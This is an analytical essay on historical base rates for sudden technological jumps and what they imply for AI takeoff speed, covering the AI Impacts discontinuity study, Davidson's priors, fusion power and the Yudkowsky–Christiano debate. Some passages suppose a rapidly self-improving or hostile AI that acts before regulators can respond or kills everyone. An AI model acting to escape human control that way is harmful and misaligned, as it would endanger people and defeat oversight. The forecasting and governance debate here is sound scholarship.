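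He judged that 19 of the 50 technologies had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the list), including those in aviation, nuclear technology, printing and radar. He guessed that four of those 12, or 8% of the list, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. The big jumps came after an average of 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology, whichever was later. He therefore estimated that a technology that has a big jump at some point has about a 1% chance of it each year.

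Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps had made him see too many. A member of AI Impacts gave him some support. The group had already studied eight of the technologies on the list. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausible big jumps, but the group, looking more closely, had confirmed only three.

Another reader thought that sorting technologies this way was nearly useless, because with enough archives and hindsight somebody can find a smooth trend behind almost any of them. The reader thought it better to ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships may have improved steadily, for example, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. This is a fair objection to using smooth graphs to reassure people, although it concerns foresight and effects more than performance.

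When Sempere later cited his 24% figure in a discussion about AI, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted it as reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but disputed several of the cases. He wrote that the first airplane did something new, but few people had been working on flight and it had little effect on anything people cared about. The use of petroleum may have risen suddenly, but that happens whenever people switch to a better product. He would have been more impressed by a jump in people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances. The type of transistor on Sempere's list was at first slower and less reliable than the type it later replaced.

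Shah also gave four reasons why the figure for AI should be much lower. The jump that worried people would have to come around human-level ability, not just at any point. Many people had worked on AI for sixty years and had presumably found the easiest improvements. Nobody could point to anything like the discovery of fission that seemed likely to cause a jump. And the jump under discussion was larger than most of those on the list. Together these reasons lowered his estimate to well below 5%, before he allowed for being wrong about the whole question.

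### From counts to probabilities

AI Impacts' numbers bear on Shah's first reason, and they give very different answers depending on the unit:

| Unit | Large robust discontinuities | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| A trend, over all the years studied | 32% of trends had at least one | About a one in three chance at some time |
| A trend, for one year | 0.001 on average | About 1% in a decade, 10% in a century |
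| A new record | 1.4% of records | About 13% in a decade with one record a year |
| An amount of progress | 14% of all progress | A 14% chance that a given level falls inside a jump |

The 32% and the 1% are compatible because many of the trends cover centuries. A reasonable starting estimate for the chance that AI will make a large jump in the next ten years is about 1%. The chance that AI will pass human level during a large jump should start at about 14%, the share of past progress that came in such jumps. Shah was answering something close to this second question.

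Counting by records overstates the chance of a jump in fields that set records often. A field that announced a new record every month would have about an 80% chance of a jump in a decade, which is far too high because monthly records are mostly small steps. Counting by years can also mislead, because some of the trends go back thousands of years with very few data points. Pooling every year of every trend lowers the rate to about 0.02% a year.

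AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* refers to an "extremely low base rate for all technologies" and finds no convincing argument for expecting a higher rate for AI, though it calls the question open. "Extremely low" fits 0.1% a year but not 14%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also cites Grace's study as evidence that large jumps are unlikely, but allows that a big enough paradigm shift could make past rates a poor guide.

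In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used base rates to estimate when AGI would arrive, but did not address jumps. He asked what someone in 2020 should have believed about that date if they knew only how long researchers had been trying to build AGI, how much effort and computing power they had used, and that they had not yet succeeded.

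Suppose that, before work begins, a forecaster gives the first year of research a 1 in *N* chance of success. In Davidson's preferred version of the method, *n* years of failure lower the next year's chance to 1 in (*N* + *n*). The chance of success at some time in the next *m* years is then:

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace amounts to setting *N* at 2. That gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20%, of AGI in the 16 years to 2036. But it implies that the Dartmouth group had an even chance of producing AGI within a year, and Davidson thought this far too high. He preferred an *N* of about 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4%.

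He arrived at 300 by comparing AGI with four reference classes. He thought the most informative was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build, and he listed 11 such successes, which took a median of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures had the best data, with about 1 in 170 resolved each year, but he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak.

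This estimate also depends on the unit. The 4% comes from counting calendar years. Counting growth in research effort gave 8%, and growth in the computing power used to train AI gave 15%, because he expected both to keep growing fast. After combining these and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

One commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that research has no clear-cut first trial, so nobody can sensibly assign it a probability. Davidson admitted that the choice of *N*, which determines most of the answer, is highly subjective. He also deliberately excluded all evidence about how capable AI systems are, so his 8% was a starting point for someone who had not yet looked at that evidence. A forecaster in 2026 has far more of it than he did in 2021.

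### Cases that nobody counts

AI Impacts' 32% is probably too high for technology in general, and the group calls its results a loose upper bound. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied cost data on 53 technologies without looking for jumps. They found that costs tend to fall exponentially, at a different rate for each technology, with random ups and downs. The pattern was regular enough that a single formula could describe the size of forecast errors.

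Other choices made AI Impacts' count too low. The group needed at least two earlier data points to measure a jump, so the first device of its kind could not count. This ruled out the Wright Flyer of 1903 as a jump in airspeed, because it is the first entry in that record. The group also set aside suggestions for which it found no data, and it did not call a jump robust if the earlier records were messy. Sempere thought this last rule excluded real jumps, and was surprised that the fall in book prices after Gutenberg's printing press did not qualify. After the study, Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had previously believed, partly because her team found many where it was not especially looking for them.

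It is not clear which of these errors is larger. The upward bias probably matters more for the 32%, since the researchers picked trends that looked promising. The omission of first devices matters more to anyone who thinks AGI will be a new kind of thing with no earlier trend.

Failed technologies cause a separate problem because they rarely leave a record that anyone can plot. All of Farmer and Lafond's technologies got far enough to have a cost history. In the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson said that even some of the best examples of quick, dramatic progress had taken more than fifty years on average, and that his list omitted the many projects that failed. Leaving out failures makes long-awaited technologies look more certain to arrive than they are. Sempere's list includes the perpetual motion machine, which physics rules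 out. Fusion power is a better test because physics allows it and capable people have expected it for seventy years.

### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as the Sun does. The United States used it in a hydrogen bomb in 1952. A power station has to release that energy gently and repeatedly, from fuel heated to tens of millions of degrees or more, and produce more energy than the whole plant uses.

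In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who had split lithium nuclei in Rutherford's laboratory, told reporters he was 90% certain that a British machine called ZETA had produced the kind of fusion a power station needs, but within months his scientists found it had not.

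American planners were more careful in 1976. They gave several dates for a demonstration plant, from 1990 to 2005, depending on how much the government spent, and warned that on the smallest budget there might never be one. In 1980 Congress set a goal of building one by the end of the century, but it did not keep up the funding. Since nobody paid for the programme the planners had described, their missed dates are weaker evidence against their judgement than Bhabha's missed date is against his.

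On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a small capsule of hydrogen fuel and got 3.15 megajoules from fusion. *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) describes this as the first fusion reaction to briefly produce more energy than it consumed. The laboratory had originally aimed to achieve this by 2012.

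The result is based only on the energy in the laser light as input. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules of electricity to produce that light, and the fusion energy was about 1% of that. Like Fermi's pile, the experiment crossed a physical threshold but had no immediate practical use. However, the first full-size plutonium reactor started up less than two years after Fermi's pile, while no comparable fusion plant had followed the laser experiment by late 2026.

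No fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes, according to *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026). Investors are nevertheless more hopeful than ever. *Nuclear fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (Tracey, 2026) puts private investment since 2021 at $14.24 billion. Companies have begun building prototype plants, and *Could nuclear fusion become economically viable?* (nuclear-news, 2026) describes a growing view that the remaining problem is more economic than scientific.

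Commonwealth Fusion Systems, one of the leading companies, promises a commercial plant by the early 2030s. It has published detailed papers on the design, but Gibney reports that some researchers want results from a working reactor before they believe the predictions. Another company, Helion, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). In September 2026, Neuhauser reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that Helion had begun to hedge about its timing.

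Davidson's formula gives a rough estimate of fusion's chances from the length of the wait alone. Counting from Bhabha's forecast, fusion has gone 71 years without a commercial plant. With *N* at 300, the chance of a first plant in the next ten years is 10/380, or about 3%. With *N* at 50, the most optimistic figure Davidson drew from his list of successes, it is about 8%.

The companies think their chances are much better. Commonwealth's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, urged a G20 meeting to avoid "the fallacy that the past is prologue", as quoted in IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026). He pointed to advanced materials, large-scale computing and AI as reasons for faster progress. He may be right. The formula counts only years of failure, so it would give the same 3% even if a working plant were a year away.

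## The argument over what these cases imply for AI

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued for several days in an online chat about how suddenly AI will become powerful. They focused on the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and drew opposite lessons from the airplane and the atomic bomb. Christiano defended gradualism, the view that AI of great impact will come after slightly weaker AI that already has large effects.

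In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explained why the speed of takeoff matters. A gradual takeoff would let researchers test systems a little weaker than people and let governments react to what they see, while a sudden one would require everything to be ready beforehand, without any trial and error.

Christiano made a testable forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes 19% a year, so he expected several years of extraordinary growth before anything more extreme. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% until AI killed everyone. Their views were closer than these forecasts suggest, because Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three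 chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### Why Christiano expects warning

Christiano relied on three general claims about how people develop technology. A slightly worse version of a device is usually easier to build than the device itself, so when many people are trying, somebody builds the worse version first. Turning a new idea into something valuable takes a lot of work. And people work where they expect large rewards. If this is right, a technology is already an industry by the time it matters, and many firms have already made the easy improvements. A lone inventor can still make a leap, but mostly in a field that others neglected because they expected little reward from it.

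He thought the Wright Flyer fitted this well. In his view, so few people were working on airplanes because they had to become much better before they would matter. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to restate the view by saying that everyone knows where the treasure is and that it won't make them rich. The record roughly supports the second claim but not the first. The Wrights knew how to control an airplane in a turn, which their rivals did not, and the French needed years to catch up. But that knowledge had almost no effect on the world until the First World War.

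Fission fits Christiano's argument less well. Several of Europe's best laboratories split uranium for more than four years without noticing, so many able researchers can work close to a large discovery and still miss it. Christiano could answer that hardly anyone expected to profit from nuclear physics in 1934, and that large investment came later. That is true, but it means the case shows only that talented researchers missed fission without such investment, and doesn't test whether more money would have helped.

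Money is no longer scarce in AI. In 2021 Christiano estimated spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions before a takeoff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares more than $400 billion of current investment in AI data centres with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project. Investment in data centres is not the same as spending on research, but AI has become the kind of large industry that Christiano's argument requires.

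### Why Yudkowsky does not

Yudkowsky agreed that every invention has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. An hour before the Chicago pile sustained a chain reaction, it almost could. The Wrights built earlier machines, but none was a powered airplane that flew 80% slower. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had released a cryptocurrency that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

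Yudkowsky needs two more premises to apply these examples to AI. The first is that general intelligence also works only when all its essential parts are in place, and the second is that an AI with those parts will improve very quickly, by running on more computers or by redesigning itself. The history of technology supports neither premise, and Yudkowsky more or less said so. He wrote that his own theory was that AGIs are mostly like AGIs, and he did not lean much on base rates. He uses the airplane and the nuclear pile as counterexamples to the rule that small effects always come before large ones, but Christiano claimed only that they usually do, which two counterexamples don't refute.

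The airplane and the nuclear reactor are also weaker counterexamples than they look. An airplane needs a minimum speed to stay up, so no slow version could have come first, but the Wrights had tested nearly everything except the engine and propellers in the air a year earlier. Fermi's team watched their pile approach a self-sustaining chain reaction for weeks, and it produced half a watt when it got there. Both thresholds were real, but the people doing the work could measure how close they were, and the first success had no practical use.

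Yudkowsky's answer to measurements of this kind was that somebody can always find a smooth curve afterwards. Alexander illustrated the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its makers publish a paper in a minor journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200, although the rate of progress never changes. A smooth curve therefore gives warning only to someone who knows in advance which level matters. Fermi knew that his level was *k* = 1, but AI researchers have no agreed equivalent.

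### Two years or two hours

The two men came closest to a precise disagreement over a quantity that Christiano proposed, the time an AI system would need to improve itself to far beyond human level without human help. This time would be absurdly long for early systems, but Christiano guessed that it might be halving every year.

Both agreed that an AI needing two years for takeoff would exist before one needing two hours. They disagreed about whether the gap between them would be more than two years. Two years is about 8,800 times as long as two hours, so getting from one to the other takes about 13 halvings. If the time needed halved once a year, the two-hour system would arrive 13 years after the two-year system, and 11 years after the two-year takeoff had finished. For the two-hour takeoff to happen first, the time would have to halve at least every eight weeks.

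Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who took part in the chat, suggested that Yudkowsky expected a different kind of curve. Early systems could never improve themselves this way, so the time they would need is infinite. At some point that time becomes finite, and Yudkowsky expected the first finite value to be small, while Christiano expected it to be large and then shrink. Christiano agreed this was probably the main disagreement.

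Yudkowsky supported his side with the example of a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 1.001 than at 0.999. Yet Fermi's reactor took about a minute to double its output, because its builders had added material a little at a time and stopped just past the threshold. The further builders overshoot the threshold, the more violently the system behaves. The comparison is therefore reassuring only if AI developers also approach in small steps and know when to stop, and a company that increases its computing power tenfold between one model and the next is not taking small steps.

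Gradual progress in this sense can still be fast. In a simple version of Christiano's model, AI output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, then doubles in six months, then in three, and so on. If the doubling time kept halving, all the remaining doublings would fit into a single year.

### The bomb as the outer limit

Christiano asked for an example of a sudden, world-changing technology other than nuclear weapons. He expected AI to be like computers, airplanes, rockets, cars or solar panels, and said Yudkowsky expected it to be like the bomb, which he regarded as the outer limit of what was plausible. Even the bomb took years and tens of billions of today's dollars. He thought it no accident that the country which built it was also spending enormous sums on other weapons. (He first suggested that the United States was outspending nearly everyone else combined, then corrected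 this to about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.)

Yudkowsky replied that with the right graph Christiano could explain away the bomb too, for example by plotting destruction against the cost of the whole project. AI Impacts' figures support him: the first bombs were an enormous jump in destructive power per kilogram but no clear improvement per dollar. Both measures are legitimate, but price mattered little to the American government, which wanted a weapon that one airplane could carry. A steady trend in what AI can do per dollar would likewise offer little protection against a buyer who wanted an advantage over everyone else and could afford it. Christiano's description of the outer limit allows for such a buyer, one able to spend $100 billion on a chance of a decisive lead.

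He had another complaint, which Yudkowsky never fully answered. Most technologies don't make a sudden jump in most years. If Yudkowsky's way of thinking made jumps likely, he should keep being surprised by the lack of them in batteries and solar panels. If it didn't, he should be able to name something that AI would do differently before it surpassed human ability. Yudkowsky said his confident predictions were about what happens after that point. He may be right about that period, but a theory that makes confident predictions only about that period gains no support from the years before it, and he shouldn't count surprising AI results as victories unless he predicted them.

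### Whether base rates apply at all

Bensinger and Rohin Shah continued the argument later that month. Cotra had summarised Christiano's view as saying that new things first appear as small, poor prototypes. Bensinger agreed that the first AGI would be poor compared with later AGI, but he saw no reason why it should also be unimpressive compared with earlier AI. He wrote that the physics does not depend on what people count as impact. A prototype airplane does little and a prototype atomic bomb destroys a city because of how wings and nuclei work.

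Bensinger imagined an alien visiting in 1800 and announcing that entirely new physics would one day let people build bombs able to level cities. He thought the history of ships, buildings and steam engines would be nearly worthless for estimating how likely such a bomb was to also set fire to the atmosphere, and that even very uncertain physics would be better. Edward Teller raised the same worry about a real bomb in 1942, and his colleagues dealt with it by calculating how fast a burning atmosphere would lose energy.

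Shah did not dispute that calculation beats a base rate when somebody can do the calculation. He was asking what to believe before anyone can. If one technology in twenty has had an immediate large impact, there may be an unidentified reason, and without further information he would expect that reason to keep applying. He would therefore start at 5% and adjust his estimate when he learned something specific. Learning that a technology involved "entirely new physics" would change it a lot.

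Shah gave the example of a random sentence generator that produces the claim that Alice, a real person about whom you know nothing, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. The claim deserves a probability of less than 10%. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise that figure a little, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot. Shah thought that nobody had yet found evidence about AI as strong as the haunted house.

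Bensinger said he would not be puzzled by someone who gave Yudkowsky's picture a 25% chance and found Yudkowsky's own confidence absurd. He was puzzled by anyone who got down to 5% merely from observing that AI is a busy, competitive field. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3. To move from 5% to 25%, a forecaster needs evidence about six times as likely to appear if AI will jump as if it will not. To reach 50%, she needs evidence 19 times as likely. The gap between the 5% and 25% estimates is a good deal smaller than the tone of the debate implied.

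Bensinger pointed out that humans can do particle physics and biochemistry, though nothing in their evolutionary past trained them for either. He concluded that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, which steam engines and telescopes never did. He compared applying the base rate for all technology to AI with walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

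Shah was not persuaded that this was the equivalent of new physics. A person in 1800 told that the bomb would work like the Sun might have supposed that the Sun was a very large fire, but Shah saw no reason to think the brain was a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network. He thought most of the question came down to whether the two were different in kind.

Others in the conversation defended the use of history on different grounds. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, said that even if inventions have nothing physical in common, they all come from people, so past cases can show how rarely people make great leaps of insight and how they tend to misjudge new machines. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, worried about consistency. If he gave a jump more than a 5% chance because it depended on unknown facts about intelligence, he did not see how to avoid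 giving more than 5% to every start-up with a plausible story about unknown facts in its own industry. He pointed to the investor Peter Thiel's companies with grand plans for physical technology, which, as far as he knew, had not come close to achieving them.

Karnofsky's test is useful because it applies to the forecaster. Anyone who sets base rates aside for AI needs a reason that would not also have applied to fusion power in 1955. Bensinger's reason, that human intelligence exists and has had enormous effects, only partly passes, because the Sun had already shown that fusion was possible and physicists knew how it worked.

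### Before or after Kitty Hawk

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's later co-author, used the airplane to sum up the dispute. In Yudkowsky's view, AI has not yet had its Wright Flyer. Large insights are still missing, and once somebody has them, a machine may simply start to think in general terms, as the Flyer started to fly. In Christiano's view, AI's Wright Flyer was AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, and researchers are now doing the same kind of long, expensive work that led from the Flyer to the airliner.

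So the airplane supports either side, depending on where in its history one places AI. That placement depends on whether general intelligence differs from what current systems do in kind or only in degree, and aviation history offers no evidence on that question.

Their main evidence was biological. Alexander estimated that the number of neurons increased roughly fourfold from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and fourfold again from chimpanzee to human. An outsider would notice little change from the first increase, but the second led to spaceships. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in design can produce many new abilities at once.

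Christiano thought brain size was probably the main difference, and that its effect was sudden because evolution had barely selected for skill at science or toolmaking. Chimpanzees gain little from being slightly better at either, so easy improvements lay unused for millions of years. AI companies want those abilities and will adopt each improvement as soon as it is available. Alexander compared evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales soar when it finally does, but few companies would have missed this for so long.

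This explains why the human case might not repeat itself, but does not rule out a repeat, because companies can only take improvements they can find. Yudkowsky's evidence also has a weakness: it consists of one event, which was not quick. People and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor some seven million years ago. Alexander noted that if the 500 million years since the Cambrian period stand for the whole history of AI, seven million come to about one year, though he called the comparison forced.

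He also used the term "reference class tennis" for exchanges in which each side answers an analogy with another analogy. One side might argue that AI will be slow because it is an invention, like the computer, and the other that it will be fast because it is an invention, like the bomb. By the same method, he wrote, one could argue that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle. He thought that neither man had entirely avoided such exchanges, and that the chimpanzee example deserved less weight than Yudkowsky gave it.

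### A paradigm that has not arrived

Yudkowsky and Soares used Wilbur Wright and Leo Szilard again in the online material for their 2025 book, this time to illustrate how badly people judge timing. The fullest recent argument for a sudden jump is *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns. Byrnes accepts most of what gradualists believe about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He thinks their progress is gradual because developers are using computing power and labour to make up for an idea they lack. He expects a different paradigm, closer to the brain, to supply the missing idea.

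His evidence that such an idea exists is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. The instructions for building it fit into a small genome, and it enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody has worked out how it operates. Byrnes guesses that once somebody does, a human-level system could be trained on something like one gaming graphics card. He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work and no more than about two years of time. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models improve themselves, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

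The philosopher Nick Bostrom's rough formula for a takeoff shows how the two forecasts differ:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

In *AI 2027*, AI research is hard and getting harder, but the effort put into it grows faster than the difficulty because AIs do the work. Byrnes thinks research under the new paradigm will be so easy that a small team will be enough, without any need for AI to improve itself.

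Christiano objects that if such a powerful idea existed, somebody in such a rich field would have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden advances that could have come many years earlier. The few exceptions he lists are wheeled suitcases, the bulging-barrel bat that baseball players adopted in 2025, Bitcoin, and "(arguably) nuclear chain reactions".

Suitcase wheels show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for decades, but they had no world-changing effects. The nuclear chain reaction changed the world, but it could not have come many years earlier, because physicists found the neutron only in 1932. Turning the chain reaction into a weapon also took factories and 125,000 people. Byrnes's argument depends on a single idea that has been overlooked for a long time, takes little work to exploit and has overwhelming effects, but none of his examples meets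 all three conditions.

He could reply that the hardware for AI already exists. The bomb took years to build because nobody had a plant for separating uranium when fission was discovered, whereas the inventor of a new AI paradigm could use chips that companies had already bought for language models. This difference makes the bomb a poor guide to how long the last stage would take.

Byrnes also compared the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. When he wrote, nobody had found a proof despite a million-dollar prize, but he thought it might still turn out to be simple. A large reward does not guarantee that someone quickly finds even a simple answer. Another objection is that language models might discover the new paradigm themselves, which would make it one more step in gradual progress. Byrnes doubts this because he expects them to remain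 research aids, like Google. He is also not sure he would care if they did, since his subject is the world after the new paradigm arrives.

Byrnes also argues directly against Christiano. He says gradualists can claim that developers will use any single advantage, such as speed or the ability to copy an AI, too early for it to cause a late jump, but they cannot claim this of every advantage, because something has to be holding progress back. He does not see what would hold back a brain-like system once it worked at all. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested in response that developers could combine the new paradigm with language models, or train it to imitate people on far more data than a brain ever sees. Half-finished versions would then already be useful, and the takeoff would be smoother.

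Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but expects neither a long wait nor a jump. Alexander used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *a* years has this chance of lasting *t* more:

*a* / (*a* + *t*)

Language models of the current type go back to 2017, nine years earlier. The chance that nothing equally important replaces them within three years is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, so the chance that something does is 25%. For a change as large as deep learning, which he dated to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years.

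This is the formula Davidson used for AGI, with *N* set at 1 instead of the 300 he preferred. A low value is easier to defend here because AI has changed paradigm several times, while nobody had built AGI. But the formula gives the chance that some new paradigm will appear, and the next one might not be the one required for AGI.

Alexander also doubted that a new paradigm would cause a jump. He argued that companies will not abandon language models while more computing power still improves them. If more computing power stops helping, he expected companies to try existing alternatives and progress to resume from where it left off, at about the same rate. The jet engine only partly fits this view, since it brought no large jump at first but later made progress much faster.

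### Whether AI has to wait for customers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole idea of a takeoff. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the term does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, uses law firms as an example. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when most firms use the tool. By this division, generative AI has so far produced mostly inventions. Narayanan adds in a set of slides that tests of a model do not show whether products built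 on it are useful. The history of the airplane has the same three stages.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. The group includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who drew the graph of engines and bird muscle.

Yudkowsky's position is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer because he agrees with them that technologies spread slowly. He has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars, because regulators can delay cars but a hostile AI would not wait for their approval. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone sells products based on the new paradigm. Both see slow adoption as a reason to expect little warning. The many historical cases of inventions spreading slowly are not evidence against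 a machine that can have large effects without spreading. For example, the only government that had the atomic bomb used it within four weeks of the first test.

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer draws on claims from outside the history of diffusion. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, they hold that people and organisations will stay in control, that human work will increasingly consist of controlling AI, and that superintelligence as people usually describe it is an incoherent idea. If the last claim is right, there is no such superintelligence for a takeoff to produce. That claim is about what intelligence can be, the question Shah and Bensinger had also arrived at. In a note to readers, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay states a worldview and does not try to answer every counterargument.

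### What policy researchers want from the bomb

Many people compare AI with nuclear weapons to draw lessons for governance, not to forecast a jump. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this. They usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and matter to the balance of power. Often the main reason is the scale of the possible harm, since there are few other precedents for a technology that could cause a global catastrophe.

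The same authors concede that AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways. AI is software, which inspectors cannot detect as they detect uranium. Private companies lead its development, it changes very quickly, and governments do not agree about its dangers as they broadly did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Some also admit that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can check which of its features were due to luck.

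Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because much of what these authors use it for requires only a loose resemblance. They borrow concepts such as deterrence and draw warnings from cases such as the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They point out that statesmen once seriously discussed giving up the bomb to an international body, which makes bold proposals for AI look less eccentric. It is also useful to know when a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

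This defence works best for the bold proposals, because it requires only that someone made them. A warning also depends on how closely AI resembles the earlier case. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, inferred from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI secrets would leak at a similar rate, leaving a leading team little time to work on safety before rivals caught up. That follows only if stolen AI designs are about as useful as stolen bomb designs. They might be more useful, because a thief who copies a finished model does not have to build the equivalent of the Hanford plutonium plant.

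People also use the comparison differently depending on their interests. Hatz found that earlier works were mostly about the 1940s, when scientists were wondering whether a bomb was possible, while more recent ones focus on the inspections and treaties of later decades. The Federation of American Scientists reported that several of the more than 60 specialists at a February 2026 meeting in Washington objected to the habit there of treating the Manhattan Project as the model for AI, since companies rather than the government are building AI.

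Even borrowed concepts can depend on Yudkowsky and Christiano's question of whether AI will advance suddenly or gradually. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. A state would have good reason to risk sabotaging a rival if the first superintelligence gave its owner a decisive lead. If AI improves gradually and rivals stay a few months apart, no single project is worth the danger of an attack, so the threat is much less credible.

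## Sudden and gradual progress in AI since 2012

Forecasters who distrust historical analogies can look at AI's own record instead. Since about 2012, most AI research has used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Researchers have measured the performance of these systems often enough to estimate how far ahead of trend the best-known advances were.

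### AlexNet, Go and the transformer

In the annual ImageNet competition, programs named the main object in photographs, choosing from a thousand categories with five guesses per photograph. The best program was wrong 28.2% of the time in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet, a neural network built at the University of Toronto, cut the error rate to 16.4% in 2012, while the runner-up's was about 26%.

At the earlier rate of 2.4 percentage points a year, AlexNet's gain of 9.4 points would have taken about four years. It took one, which put AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend. This estimate is shaky because the trend is based on only two earlier results. Methods changed much more than scores did, with nearly every serious entrant switching to neural networks within about two years. Researchers had already trained networks of this kind in the 1980s. AlexNet's builders used a bigger network,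 far more photographs and two graphics cards made for video games.

The game of Go is probably the best example of sudden progress. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one in March 2016. Two years earlier, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, had guessed that beating a top professional would take perhaps ten more years.

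Go players measure differences in strength by how many extra stones the weaker player needs for an even game. Paul Christiano estimated that AlphaGo's self-taught successor, AlphaZero, was 7 to 10 stones ahead of the earlier trend. At about a stone a year, that is up to ten years of progress. He attributed around three of the stones to greater computing power and put the remaining lead at about six years. He also pointed out that DeepMind had put much more engineering effort into AlphaGo than had gone into any earlier Go program. This fits his general view that leaps happen in fields where few people have invested much.

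The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the design behind today's language models. Earlier models called LSTMs processed text one word at a time and compressed it into a fixed-size memory. A transformer uses a method called attention to draw directly on any earlier word. Translation researchers had added attention to the older networks in 2014, and others had extended it before the Google researchers designed a model that kept attention and removed the older network.

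According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, replacing LSTMs with transformers made a huge difference, which grows as models get larger. Yet the best performance at predicting text jumped little or not at all when transformers arrived, though it may have improved faster afterwards. The jet engine had a similar effect on airspeed records. A small transformer was only somewhat better than a small LSTM, so most of the benefit came later, when companies paid for much larger models.

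### Fast gains in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, but the best AI systems scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

The setup is the software that passes the puzzle to the model and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes its effect on an ARC test, apparently the same one. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the score of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model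 produced a sixth as much text. The model had not changed, so a reader who saw only the two scores could have mistaken the effect of a better setup for a sudden gain in ability.

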